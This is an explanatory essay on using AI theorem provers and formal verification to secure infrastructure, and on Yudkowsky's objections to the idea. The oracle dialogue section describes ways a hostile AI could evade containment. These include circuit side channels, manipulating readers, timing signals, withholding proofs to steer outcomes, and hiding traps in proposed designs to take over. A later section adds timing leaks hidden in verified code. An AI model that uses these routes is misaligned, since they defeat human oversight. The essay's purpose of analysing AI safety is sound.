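# Can a narrow theorem-proving AI secure the world's infrastructure without dangerous general capability?

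## What proving software correct involves, and what "narrow" can mean

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as its designers require. Some researchers hope that an AI that only writes requirements and code, and proves that the code meets the requirements, could make the world's critical systems resistant to attack, including attack by hostile AI. The dispute is over whether such an AI could be capable enough to protect those systems and still too limited to be dangerous itself.

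Attackers often get into computers through bugs. For example, as Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*, a program may write more data into a section of memory than it can hold, corrupting other data in ways that an intruder can exploit. Hardening means rebuilding or repairing systems so that whole classes of attack become impossible or much harder. Verification is one way to do this. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program free of bugs cost ten times as much as building it, so only critical areas such as cryptography justified the expense. Startups and large AI laboratories now hope to do in hours or days what takes human experts years.

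### One small function

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program or device must do or never do. The implementation is the code that is supposed to obey it. For a single function, the specification is usually a contract. The Viper Project's *Basic Specifications*, a tutorial for a tool that verifies Go programs, divides the contract into a precondition, which states when other code may call the function, and a postcondition, which states what holds when the function returns.

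The tutorial's example is absolute value, the function that turns −5 into 5 and leaves 5 alone. The code returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. An obvious first claim is that the result is never negative. Tests on −5, 0 and 1 all pass.

The claim is false. A 32-bit integer can hold any whole number from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the positive counterpart of the lowest number does not fit. Negating −2,147,483,648 wraps round and gives back −2,147,483,648. This is one bad input among about 4.3 billion, so a tester who tried a million random inputs would have roughly one chance in 4,300 of hitting it.

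A verifier can find the failing input directly. In CppVerify's *Your first verified function*, a lesson on a similar tool for C++, the verifier rejects the claim and reports the lowest integer as a counterexample. This is a refutation, a formal proof that a claimed property is false, here by giving an input that breaks it. Provers do not always produce one. A user of a verifier for C once asked a mailing list why four automatic provers had confirmed 13 of the 14 conditions for an absolute-value function and returned "unknown" for the last. In *Example for jessie*, Cuoq (2010) replied that the last condition was false for the lowest integer, and that he often used the same example to show people what verification is good for. "Unknown" is a weaker answer than a refutation because it leaves open whether the claim is false or merely hard to prove.

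Similar overflow errors also occur outside tutorials. Mistral, a French AI company, says its proving model Leanstral 1.5 scanned 57 open-source repositories and found five previously unknown bugs, including an overflow in a Rust library for handling integers (The Decoder, *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*).

Cuoq's remedy was to change the contract. Add the precondition that x is not −2,147,483,648, and the claim becomes provable in two cases. If x is negative, it is at least −2,147,483,647, so −x lies between 1 and 2,147,483,647, which fits and is positive. If x is not negative, the function returns x itself, which is zero or more. Every allowed input falls under one case or the other, so the argument covers all 4.3 billion of them without running the program once. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, write the general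 form of such a goal as

∀x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x)),

where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition: for every input that satisfies P, the program's output satisfies Q.

The precondition makes the function's caller responsible for ruling out the awkward number, so the Viper Project's tool inspects every call and reports an error wherever it cannot show that the caller meets the precondition. If the number arrives over a network, no verified caller has ruled it out, and someone has to write code that checks it on arrival.

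A worse problem is that a program that always returns 0 satisfies the contract, because 0 is never negative. A proof that it meets the contract would be valid even though the program is useless. We can fix this by adding a second clause to the postcondition, requiring the result to equal x or −x. Together the two clauses permit exactly one answer for each input, so the always-zero program fails on every input except 0.

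So a prover can refute claims as well as prove them, which helps people who are still working out what they want to claim. But a proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification. A better prover would not have exposed the always-zero program, because the proof was valid for a faulty specification.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is written out so fully that a simple program can check every step. Finding one means searching an enormous space of candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, a manifesto for controlling advanced AI by means of proof, point out that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If each position allowed only two symbols, a 40-symbol proof would be one of about 1.1 trillion strings, and every further symbol would double the count.

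Splitting the problem greatly reduces the search. Two independent proofs of 20 symbols each have only about 2.1 million candidates between them. A prover, an AI system that searches for formal proofs, therefore usually breaks a goal into smaller statements, called lemmas, and tries to prove them one at a time. Choosing the lemmas also takes skill. A proposed lemma may imply the goal but be false, so the system that Li and colleagues built tests each lemma on random inputs and discards the whole plan if any input shows a lemma to be false.

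Checking a proof needs none of this ingenuity. A proof checker, the small program that accepts or rejects a formal proof, only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for MetaMath, one of the older proof systems, that is 300 lines of Python long and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants, software in which people or AI systems write specifications and proofs and have a machine check them. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, describe the core of Lean's checker as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms.

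Checking a proof takes much less effort than finding it, even when the proof is very large. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to read, but Lean's checker could verify it without anyone having to trust Claude. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts.

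They did have to trust other things, known as the trusted base, which must all be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. *Trust* reproduces a list by Mario Carneiro, a Lean developer, that includes the soundness of Lean's logic, the correct working of the operating system and hardware, and, for a program that people will actually run, the compilers that turn it into machine code. The specification belongs in the trusted base too. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and even its strictest checking procedure assumes that a human has stated the theorem correctly. Checkers also have bugs. In July 2026, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* announced a fix for a kernel bug that a malicious program could have used to get a false theorem accepted. Running several independently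 written kernels reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

When one recent verified program was tested, the bugs turned up in code its proofs didn't cover. According to a talk on Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. That theorem alone has the same gap as "never negative", since a pair of functions that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, but the project's proofs covered the compression format as well. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post, reports that a Claude agent, set to attack the result with more than 105 million automated trials, found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find that a 156-byte file claiming to contain several exabytes would crash the part that reads archives, for which nobody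 had proved anything. It also found an overflow in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base and supports every compiled Lean program. The runtime added 24 to a requested size near the largest 64-bit number, and the sum wrapped round, much as in the absolute-value example, so the program set aside only about 23 bytes for a huge block of data.

### The jobs in hardening a real system

Proving is one job among several. The table sets them out with the absolute-value function standing in for a real system.

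| Job | In the absolute-value example | Is it theorem proving? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to protect | Deciding that this function matters enough to verify | No |
| Modelling the system | Describing 32-bit arithmetic exactly, uneven range included | No |
| Writing the specification | Excluding one input and stating the two clauses about the result | No, though a refutation can expose a bad draft |
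| Writing the code | "If x is negative, return −x; otherwise return x" | No, though an AI may write code and proof together |
| Proving | The argument by two cases | Yes |
| Deploying | Compiling the function, replacing the old version, guarding against the excluded input | Mostly not, though proofs can cover the callers |

In a real system, the other rows involve more work. For a controller in a water plant, the model has to cover pumps and valves as well as arithmetic, and someone has to take the old controller out of service to install the new one.

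Even work done entirely inside a proof assistant consists largely of tasks other than proving theorems. An engineer at the software company Galois used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, to translate an old research paper about concurrent programs into Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes proving individual theorems as only one small part of the job. The rest was deciding what concepts the theory needed, expressing them in Lean, breaking up large theorems and working out why Lean had rejected something. More than half of the resulting code consisted of definitions, and the kernel cannot certify that those are the right ones. The tasks also depend on each other. One theorem turned out to be false because of a data type chosen much earlier, and fixing the problem required replacing the type and reworking the definitions and proofs that used it.

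Some teams use AI only for the proving. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe verifying cryptographic code with a pipeline in which conventional tools translate the program into Lean, libraries supply the mathematical specifications, and AI provers only complete the remaining proofs. Li and colleagues likewise assume that the program and specification already exist in Lean, and leave the translation of informal requirements out of scope. An AI can therefore be confined to the "proving" row of the table, but it then relies on people or other software for all the other rows.

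### Three senses of "narrow"

People who call a theorem-proving AI narrow can mean quite different things, and the safety claim changes with the meaning.

An AI is narrow in skill if it lacks abilities outside its task. The safety claim is that such a system could not plan a cyberattack or talk its way past an operator, even if someone stole it and asked it to. Supporting that claim would require testing for abilities outside the task, because specialised training does not show that they are missing. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a small prover for its specific purpose, but they started from Qwen-3-8B, a general language model.

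An AI is narrow in output if it can affect the world only through a restricted channel, such as a proof that a checker must accept. Such an AI may still be brilliant or hostile. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this sense when they argue that a proof's validity doesn't depend on the aims of the AI that wrote it, which is why they would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. This safety claim fails if the channel leaks, which could easily happen with Lean files. The Lean Language Reference warns that these files can contain code that performs arbitrary actions when someone builds them, so a file from an untrusted author needs an isolated environment even before anyone checks the proof.

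An AI is narrow in use if it is a general system that people have assigned only one kind of task. Claude Code at Galois was narrow only in this sense. It could run other programs on the engineer's computer, subject to permission, and a Claude agent also carried out the attack on the verified compression library. The safety claim depends on the people who assign the tasks and on the system keeping to them, and it doesn't cover what else the system could do.

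How much a narrow AI would have to achieve is a separate question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, uses the term "pivotal act" for a single large action that prevents anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. A weak pivotal act is one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform, and Yudkowsky says that none exists. Hardening infrastructure could fall far short of that standard and still stop many ordinary attacks, so it may be worth doing even if it cannot save the world.

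## The case for a narrow prover and a trusted checker

The hopeful view rests on the fact that a short program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Tegmark and Omohundro based a plan for controlling advanced AI on this. One part of the plan is to harden ordinary computer systems. The most ambitious part is to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, only as software proved safe.

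### Four steps and a checker

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge a program needs, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. For a login program, the first step is deciding how the computer will recognise its users. The second is stating "nobody gets in without valid credentials" mathematically, which they think is quite easy. The third is writing the program, and the fourth is proving that it meets the specification for every sequence of inputs an attacker could send.

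People once performed all four steps. By 2023, machine learning was already better than people at discovery for many tasks, such as translation, where trained systems outperform any program that people know how to write by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to take over coding and proving too, because human labour is too slow. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

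Under this proposal, people would control the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out, and AI would be forbidden to write the proof checker. An AI that wrote the specification could make it too weak, and an AI that wrote the checker could make it accept false proofs. Either would make the "proof" of safety worthless. If people control both, they need to understand only the specification and a few hundred lines of checker, not the proof, the code or the AI that produced them.

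This arrangement also works well with unreliable AI. As ARIA puts it, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A prover that fails 99 times and succeeds once has still produced a valid proof, and the failures waste only computing time.

### Carrying the proof to the machine

Proofs don't protect anyone if computers keep running unproved code, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose proof-carrying code, an idea the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. The supplier sends a program with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. The receiving computer checks the proof against the program it received, and runs the program only if the check passes. The supplier can therefore be a stranger or an AI. If someone alters the program in transit, the altered version either fails the check or still meets the specification.

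Necula originally applied the method to fairly modest properties such as type safety, which roughly means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro expect machine learning to extend it to much richer properties, because it can find proofs too complex for people to write. They also expect checking to take little time, since an operating system could record which programs had passed and check each one only once.

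The obvious target for an attack is the computer that does the checking. They therefore want provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices that can be proven to meet formal specifications. Their examples include a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key, and a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most modern AI, that cannot run a program without a valid proof. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks an action against formal rules before the action can happen. A DNA synthesiser under such a contract would make nothing until it received a proof that the order met its safety rules. Other contracts would govern how people change the rules, for instance by fixing a voting procedure.

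Tegmark and Omohundro apply these ideas to a scenario in which terrorists use AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to synthesise it and spread it by drone. The design software would produce only designs provably safe for humans, and the chips would run only certified design software. The synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before they started. Someone who got past one barrier would still face the others.

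Much of this hardware doesn't exist, as they acknowledge. Their open problems include a rigorous theory of compliant hardware and proofs that a device will detect every physically possible form of tampering. Engineers can already build devices that delete their cryptographic keys when they detect an intruder, but a vandal could easily exploit this to disable the device. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposed designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody could pick, which has become a small test of the whole idea. A commenter offered to bet up to $10,000, to be settled by the end of 2026, that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail.

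### What to protect first

Tegmark and Omohundro rank their targets by danger, with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, followed by the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those factories. Control over the chips would also let people limit how fast the most advanced AI develops.

They also list targets that are easier to specify: logins, blockchains, critical infrastructure and protocols for private communication. For infrastructure, they would verify how the systems fit together as well as each system separately. These targets matter because work on them can start before anyone has defined "harm" mathematically. To show how poor existing security has been, they mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. The example doesn't support their case well, though, because 00000000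 was the correct code, so a proof that the missiles would launch only on the correct code wouldn't have helped.

ARIA gives a better argument for starting with computers. Attackers currently have the advantage because they need only one workable chain of flaws, while defenders must secure every entry point. ARIA attributes this to how people currently build software. An attacker who can only send data to a system succeeds by finding an input that puts the code into a state its designers never intended. If someone has proved that no such input exists, the attacker can't find one, however good their AI is.

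The claim covers only what ARIA calls pure cyber. It excludes misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers, attackers who trick employees, and physical side channels, which leak information through things like a chip's power use. Drawing on industry reports, ARIA estimates that pure cyber makes up 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of the losses for other defences to prevent. ARIA still values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more.

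### Does a missing proof mean there is a way in?

Tegmark and Omohundro go further, arguing that proof is probably the only route to safety. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his better-known incompleteness theorem), under which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of them. A model is any structure that fits the axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

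Write T for the axioms that describe a system and S for the safety property. What the theorem gives us is:

if T does not prove S, then some model of T makes S false.

But that model need not be the actual machine. Suppose we specify in T only that a lock opens for the right key. T doesn't imply that the lock stays shut for other keys, so we can't prove from T that only the right key opens it. By the theorem, some possible lock fits T and opens for a wrong key. The actual lock may still be good, in which case we have found only that T describes it incompletely.

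The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If T includes the false assumption that burglars can reach the mechanism only through the keyhole, there may be a valid proof that they cannot get in, even though a burglar with a drill can.

The argument does hold for a finite-state machine that T describes completely. Either some state that the machine can reach violates S, in which case an attack exists, or none does, in which case a list of all the reachable states is a proof of safety. But that list can be extremely long. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A safe system may therefore have a proof of its safety that nobody will ever find or be able to write down, so failing to find a proof, even after a long search, doesn't show that an attack exists.

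Some attacks are possible in principle but too unlikely to matter. Someone who guesses a 256-bit secret key at random has about one chance in 10^77 of being right. Because such a guess could succeed, the claim that nobody who starts without the key can ever get into the system it protects is strictly false and can't be proved. Cryptographers instead prove that an attacker with limited computing power has a negligible chance of success, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend this work as the model for reasoning about adversaries.

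So the theorem doesn't establish that unproved systems are open to attack. A weaker argument is more convincing. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that good programmers always have an argument in mind for why their code is correct, which is a reason to expect well-organised programs to have manageable proofs. If engineers can't find a proof for an old system, they can replace it with one designed to have a proof. This was rarely affordable when people did all the work, but cheap AI labour could change that.

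### A guarantee relative to a model

Tegmark and Omohundro later joined fifteen other researchers in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which makes a description of the AI system's surroundings an explicit part of the guarantee. The proposal requires three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

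For an AI controlling a water plant, the world model would describe the pumps, valves and flows, and perhaps how they fail. The specification might require the chance of contaminated water leaving the plant to stay below one in a million per year. The verifier would have to show that the controller stays within that limit in every situation in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues would accept any of three guarantees: a proof that nothing bad can happen, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or, where nobody can find a proof, an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. They want the world model to account for uncertainty whether or not the odds are known. It should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of assuming too many dangers. Ideally, the public would decide the acceptable level of risk through collective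 deliberation.

They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging up to a point, but unlike the natural forces acting on a bridge, attackers look for whatever a world model's makers left out. Some critics think this difference defeats the plan.

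### How narrow does the AI have to be?

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan does not require an AI that is narrow in skill. They expect very capable systems to write the code and find the proofs, and they rely on the checker to make that safe, so their AI is narrow only in output. They concede in one place that they may need general ability. They want to deploy AGI itself as verified code because neural networks look too messy to verify directly, and this requires turning what a trained network knows into ordinary code.

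One method is to have the AI write down its own knowledge, as a physicist can write down the laws by which objects fall. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI may need to reach AGI level before it can do this, since humans are the only species that does it fairly well. Some researchers believe that would already be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro's alternative is for a second AI to examine the first one's network and extract its algorithms, which is part of a field called mechanistic interpretability. They were hopeful about this in 2023, but they were describing a research aim.

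The concession weakens the plan for AGI much more than the plan for infrastructure. Engineers already know how a login or a water pump should work, so they don't have to extract that knowledge from a neural network before verifying the software.

Goldhaber and Omohundro come closest to claiming that the AI could be a specialist. In their hopeful scenario, some group fine-tunes Llama 4, a language model from Meta, giving it further training to make it a powerful generator of verified software and hardware. The new model spreads widely, organisations give it their documentation and code, and it returns provably secure replacements, so that the world's "software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear."

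This describes a specialist tool, but it doesn't show that the tool would be harmless, since Llama 4 is a general model, as is the one behind Li and colleagues' prover. Goldhaber and Omohundro don't rely on the tool being weak, either. They expected the most powerful models to become widely available anyway, to attackers as well as defenders, and hoped that secure infrastructure would make the attackers' models less dangerous. The claim that the prover would be narrow in skill needs a separate argument.

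### The two-year forecast

In August 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers in the field thought AI theorem proving at the level of human PhDs was likely about two years away. They concluded that it was better to prepare for the coming tools than to spend a year building something with the existing ones. They suggested that by then an AI might turn a specification into a formally verified program in an afternoon.

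"PhD level" was never a defined test, so nobody can score the forecast exactly. At the time of the forecast, the state of the art was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that had just reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so the models only had to write the code and the proofs. The verified version of the zlib compression library followed in early 2026. The AI used for it had no special training in theorem proving, as Ammann (2026) points out in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Zlib is everyday software rather than a contest problem, though Ammann still regards formal methods as a tool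 for specialists.

AI got better at proving theorems, as forecast, though these results don't show that it had reached PhD level. The rest of the scenario didn't happen. Vulnerabilities have not rapidly disappeared, and Ammann describes a standing backlog of flaws that defenders know how to fix but have not yet patched. The proving ability also came largely from general models, and this soon led the people who had meant to build a specialised model to change their plans.

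### ARIA changes course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. David Dalrymple, first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, initially led it. The original aim was to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", which Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* defines as an AI system for understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped that working examples would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

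The plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA's list of funding calls, *Safeguarded AI*, shows that the winner would have had to meet strong standards of governance and security, which suggests that ARIA thought the result could do harm in the wrong hands.

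Dalrymple then stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, he explains that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive by default, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA dropped the specialised systems because it expected general ones to make them unnecessary, so it never found out whether a specialised prover would have worked or been safer.

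Instead, ARIA is building tools that work with whatever models other companies produce. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires but now use the open internet. ARIA will release the tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes the big AI companies will also use them to train better reasoners, which he calls a win-win. People who wanted a narrow AI to do the proving may disagree, since the tools would help make general models more capable.

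ARIA has also put less emphasis on the gatekeeper. It cancelled its second round of funding for applications in physical systems because, according to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get the same AI without one. Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple in spring 2026. That May, in a revised programme thesis also titled *Safeguarded AI*, she judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and made society's resilience the new focus, while the £18 million went to the tools.

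ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles. Each team builds and verifies something for six weeks, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the original team spends the last week studying the results and choosing the next target. The programme ends in late 2027, so these projects are still a test of whether AI can make verification practical at scale.

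One of the open questions Ammann lists is how far the programme can avoid relying on trust in the AI. The programme assumes that AI agents can speed up verification without being trusted blindly, but she acknowledges that how much they help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A checker that rejects bad proofs still can't make an uncooperative model produce good ones.

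## The case that any AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to protect the world

Yudkowsky grants that people might be able to build a safe AI that only proves theorems. He objects that such an AI wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one, and that any AI able to stop them would itself be dangerous. His objection would apply even if the model cooperated and every proof it produced were valid.

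### Alice, Bob and the provability oracle

The argument is easiest to follow in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an undated dialogue on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained many of his ideas about AI. Alice keeps proposing restrictions to make an AI safe, and Bob keeps asking whether they work and what the AI would then be good for. Bob works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

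Alice starts with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob compares it with a genie, an AI that acts in the world. A genie that could build its own nanotechnology might hold off other dangerous AIs, at least for a while. How an oracle's answers would do that is much harder to see. Someone could ask the oracle to write the code for a genie, but then the oracle would be no easier to build safely than the genie. So Alice has to show that the extra safety is worth the lost usefulness. Bob says that if the oracle were only 0.01% safer, it would definitely be a bad trade.

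Alice moves the computer to a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to Earth. Bob replies that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on the currents in the computer's circuits, which a clever enough AI might exploit. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. He says it can still manipulate the person who reads its answers. She decides not to tell it that humans exist, but he thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits. When Bob points out that the AI could send signals through the timing of its answers, she controls the timing as well.

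Bob asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice would ask the AI which of two policies is better for getting humanity out of danger. Bob thinks a hostile AI could use even that answer to steer the world towards a future run by another hostile AI, because it could coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet.

Under Alice's last restriction, nobody has to trust the AI's claims. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The AI sends a proof to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the verifier. The AI's output is about as narrow as it could be. Bob agrees that the system might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless."

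Alice suggests asking about the Riemann Hypothesis, the conjecture behind Alpöge's Lean proof. When Bob asks how that would save the world, she answers that the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob agrees that some fields would advance by decades, but thinks MIRI's own would advance by only a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems. Its researchers have almost never gone more than perhaps seven days knowing exactly which theorem they wanted but not whether it was true.

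So Alice asks whether the AI could also suggest theorems, for instance by outlining a design for an AI that keeps its goals when it builds a successor. This worries Bob again, because it lifts the restriction that made the oracle safe but useless. An AI that proposes a design and proves something about it could hide a trap in the parts that the theorem doesn't cover. It would have many ways to influence how people build future AIs, and Bob can't rule out that one of them would let it take over.

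A commenter on the page observes that the oracle is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver. A SAT solver is a program that takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and looks for values that make the formula true. They are equivalent because one can write "this theorem has a proof of at most n symbols" as such a formula, with variables that spell out the proof. The comparison suggests the oracle is more useful than Bob thinks, since engineers have long used SAT solvers to search chip designs for errors.

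The comments also explain how to get more than one bit out of such a machine. A user asks whether there is a solution that starts with 1, then whether there is one that starts with 0, and continues digit by digit. Extracting a 1,000-bit program this way would take about a thousand questions. But a hostile AI can withhold a proof it has found, so every question gives it another chance to influence the result. By choosing whether to answer each of ten questions, it can pick from 1,024 patterns of response. Alice's oracle therefore becomes less safe as people ask it more questions, and hardening the world's software would require a great many.

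### The argument as five premises

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 reasons to expect that building AGI will kill everyone. He calls it a poorly organised list of rants. Bensinger, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, warns that people who expect ruin don't do so because of one crisp deduction. Still, five of Yudkowsky's points fit together into an argument against relying on weak AI:

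1. **A weak AI doesn't remove the danger (point 5).** Somebody else will build a stronger one later. If all we wanted were an object that does nothing dangerous, Yudkowsky says, we could use a sponge, but a sponge wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.
2. **There is no weak pivotal act (point 7).** It takes a lot of power to prevent every other group from building a dangerous AI, and nothing with that much power is safe merely because it is weak. If the job needed so little ability, people could do it now without waiting for AI.
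3. **Useful skills bring dangerous skills with them (point 8).** An AI that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue cars, so developers can't train only the abilities they want.
4. **There is no safe place to practise (point 11).** Developers can't let an AI fail a million times at a world-changing task. It would have to learn on cheap, safe tasks and then apply what it had learned to a very different and dangerous one, and its good behaviour would have to carry over too.
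5. **People can't check an output that would save the world (point 30).** If they could work out everything that a plan would do, the AI that wrote it would be much weaker than they are in that field.

It follows that an AI able to protect the world must also be able to destroy it, so its makers have to rely on its design or its goals to keep it safe.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs. He says he doesn't advocate this. He uses it to show roughly how much power an AI would need, and thinks it overstates the requirement only slightly. An AI that could find and burn every GPU using tiny machines would have to operate in a complicated world, with abilities that could kill everyone if it went wrong.

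The argument depends heavily on a short deadline, because with decades to spare, people could try things, fail and learn. Bensinger expects humanity to destroy itself within five years, plausibly within months, of inventing AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at a human level. Once the technology spreads, the least careful people in the world will have it too. A careful group therefore has to use its own AI to stop them, and Bensinger thinks even the most careful group would probably fail to make an AI that powerful safe.

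### Does the argument apply to infrastructure?

Bob's complaint that researchers seldom know which theorem they want applies much less to software. Before anyone rewrote the zlib compression library in Lean, it was obvious that decompressing a compressed file should return the original. It is equally obvious that a program shouldn't write outside its own memory. The program's owner would learn something valuable from an oracle that output a single 1 for that claim, even if nobody saw the proof.

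But somebody has to write the program first. If the AI writes it, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, the AI outputs much more than one bit. The program must meet its specification, but the AI chooses everything the specification leaves open. Suppose the specification for a login program leaves open how long the program takes to reject a wrong password. A hostile AI could make the delay reveal how much of the password was right, and the proof would still be valid. This is a smaller version of Bob's worry about letting the AI suggest theorems. People can reduce the risk by specifying more, or avoid it by writing the code themselves and using the AI only for the proof.

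#### Work that people could do but can't afford

Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists includes the condition that "we can't just go do that right now". He argues that people who must wait for AI are waiting for a system that can do something they couldn't work out for themselves. Hardening doesn't fit this description, since people already know how to verify software but usually don't, because of the cost.

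AI may greatly reduce the human labor that verification requires. xm4ch1n3 (2026), a blogger, describes how Theorem, a verification company, translated all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq into Lean and proved that the translations matched the originals. This took about two person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand, a roughly 350-fold reduction. The people who verified seL4 managed about 340 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, or about eight with a 350-fold reduction. The reduction would probably be much smaller for an old operating system, because a textbook already has clean definitions. Even a 20-fold reduction would make many projects practical that aren't now.

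lc (2026), in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, makes a similar point from experience. lc, a pseudonymous LessWrong user who works on the security of their own applications, finds AI much better at security research than they are. It can read a program's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases before lc has had a coffee. But as of about April 2026, lc thought it did basically nothing that they couldn't have followed if it had explained its steps. It was useful largely because it was fast and didn't get tired, so it made improvements that lc wouldn't have bothered with.

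Yudkowsky divides tasks into those people can do now and those that need an AI with superhuman insight. This leaves out tasks that people know how to do but don't have the labour for. An AI can therefore be very useful without knowing how to do anything its users don't, but this doesn't show that hardening is a weak pivotal act.

#### Practice and checking

Theorem proving also has the safe training ground that Yudkowsky says is missing for world-saving tasks, since a prover can fail millions of times without harming anyone. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected AI to do large projects in roughly this way. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he thought developers would train systems on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, at first with many people involved. lc considers this a very good prediction of how companies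 train and use models in 2026.

Working in small steps suits verification, because provers already work lemma by lemma. Installing the result is different, because the operators of a power grid can't switch it over to new software a million times to see what happens. But they can test on simulations and replace one substation at a time, and a single failure wouldn't kill everyone.

A machine-checked proof answers part of Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check an output that would save the world. He assumes that checking a plan means understanding all its effects. A proof checker makes that unnecessary for any property people can state, if the trusted base is sound. Christiano goes further, saying that checking is much easier than generating in virtually every field. His claim is about practical experience in research and development, where people usually aren't trying to deceive whoever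 checks their work. Proof checking doesn't depend on the author's honesty, so his claim is stronger here than in most fields.

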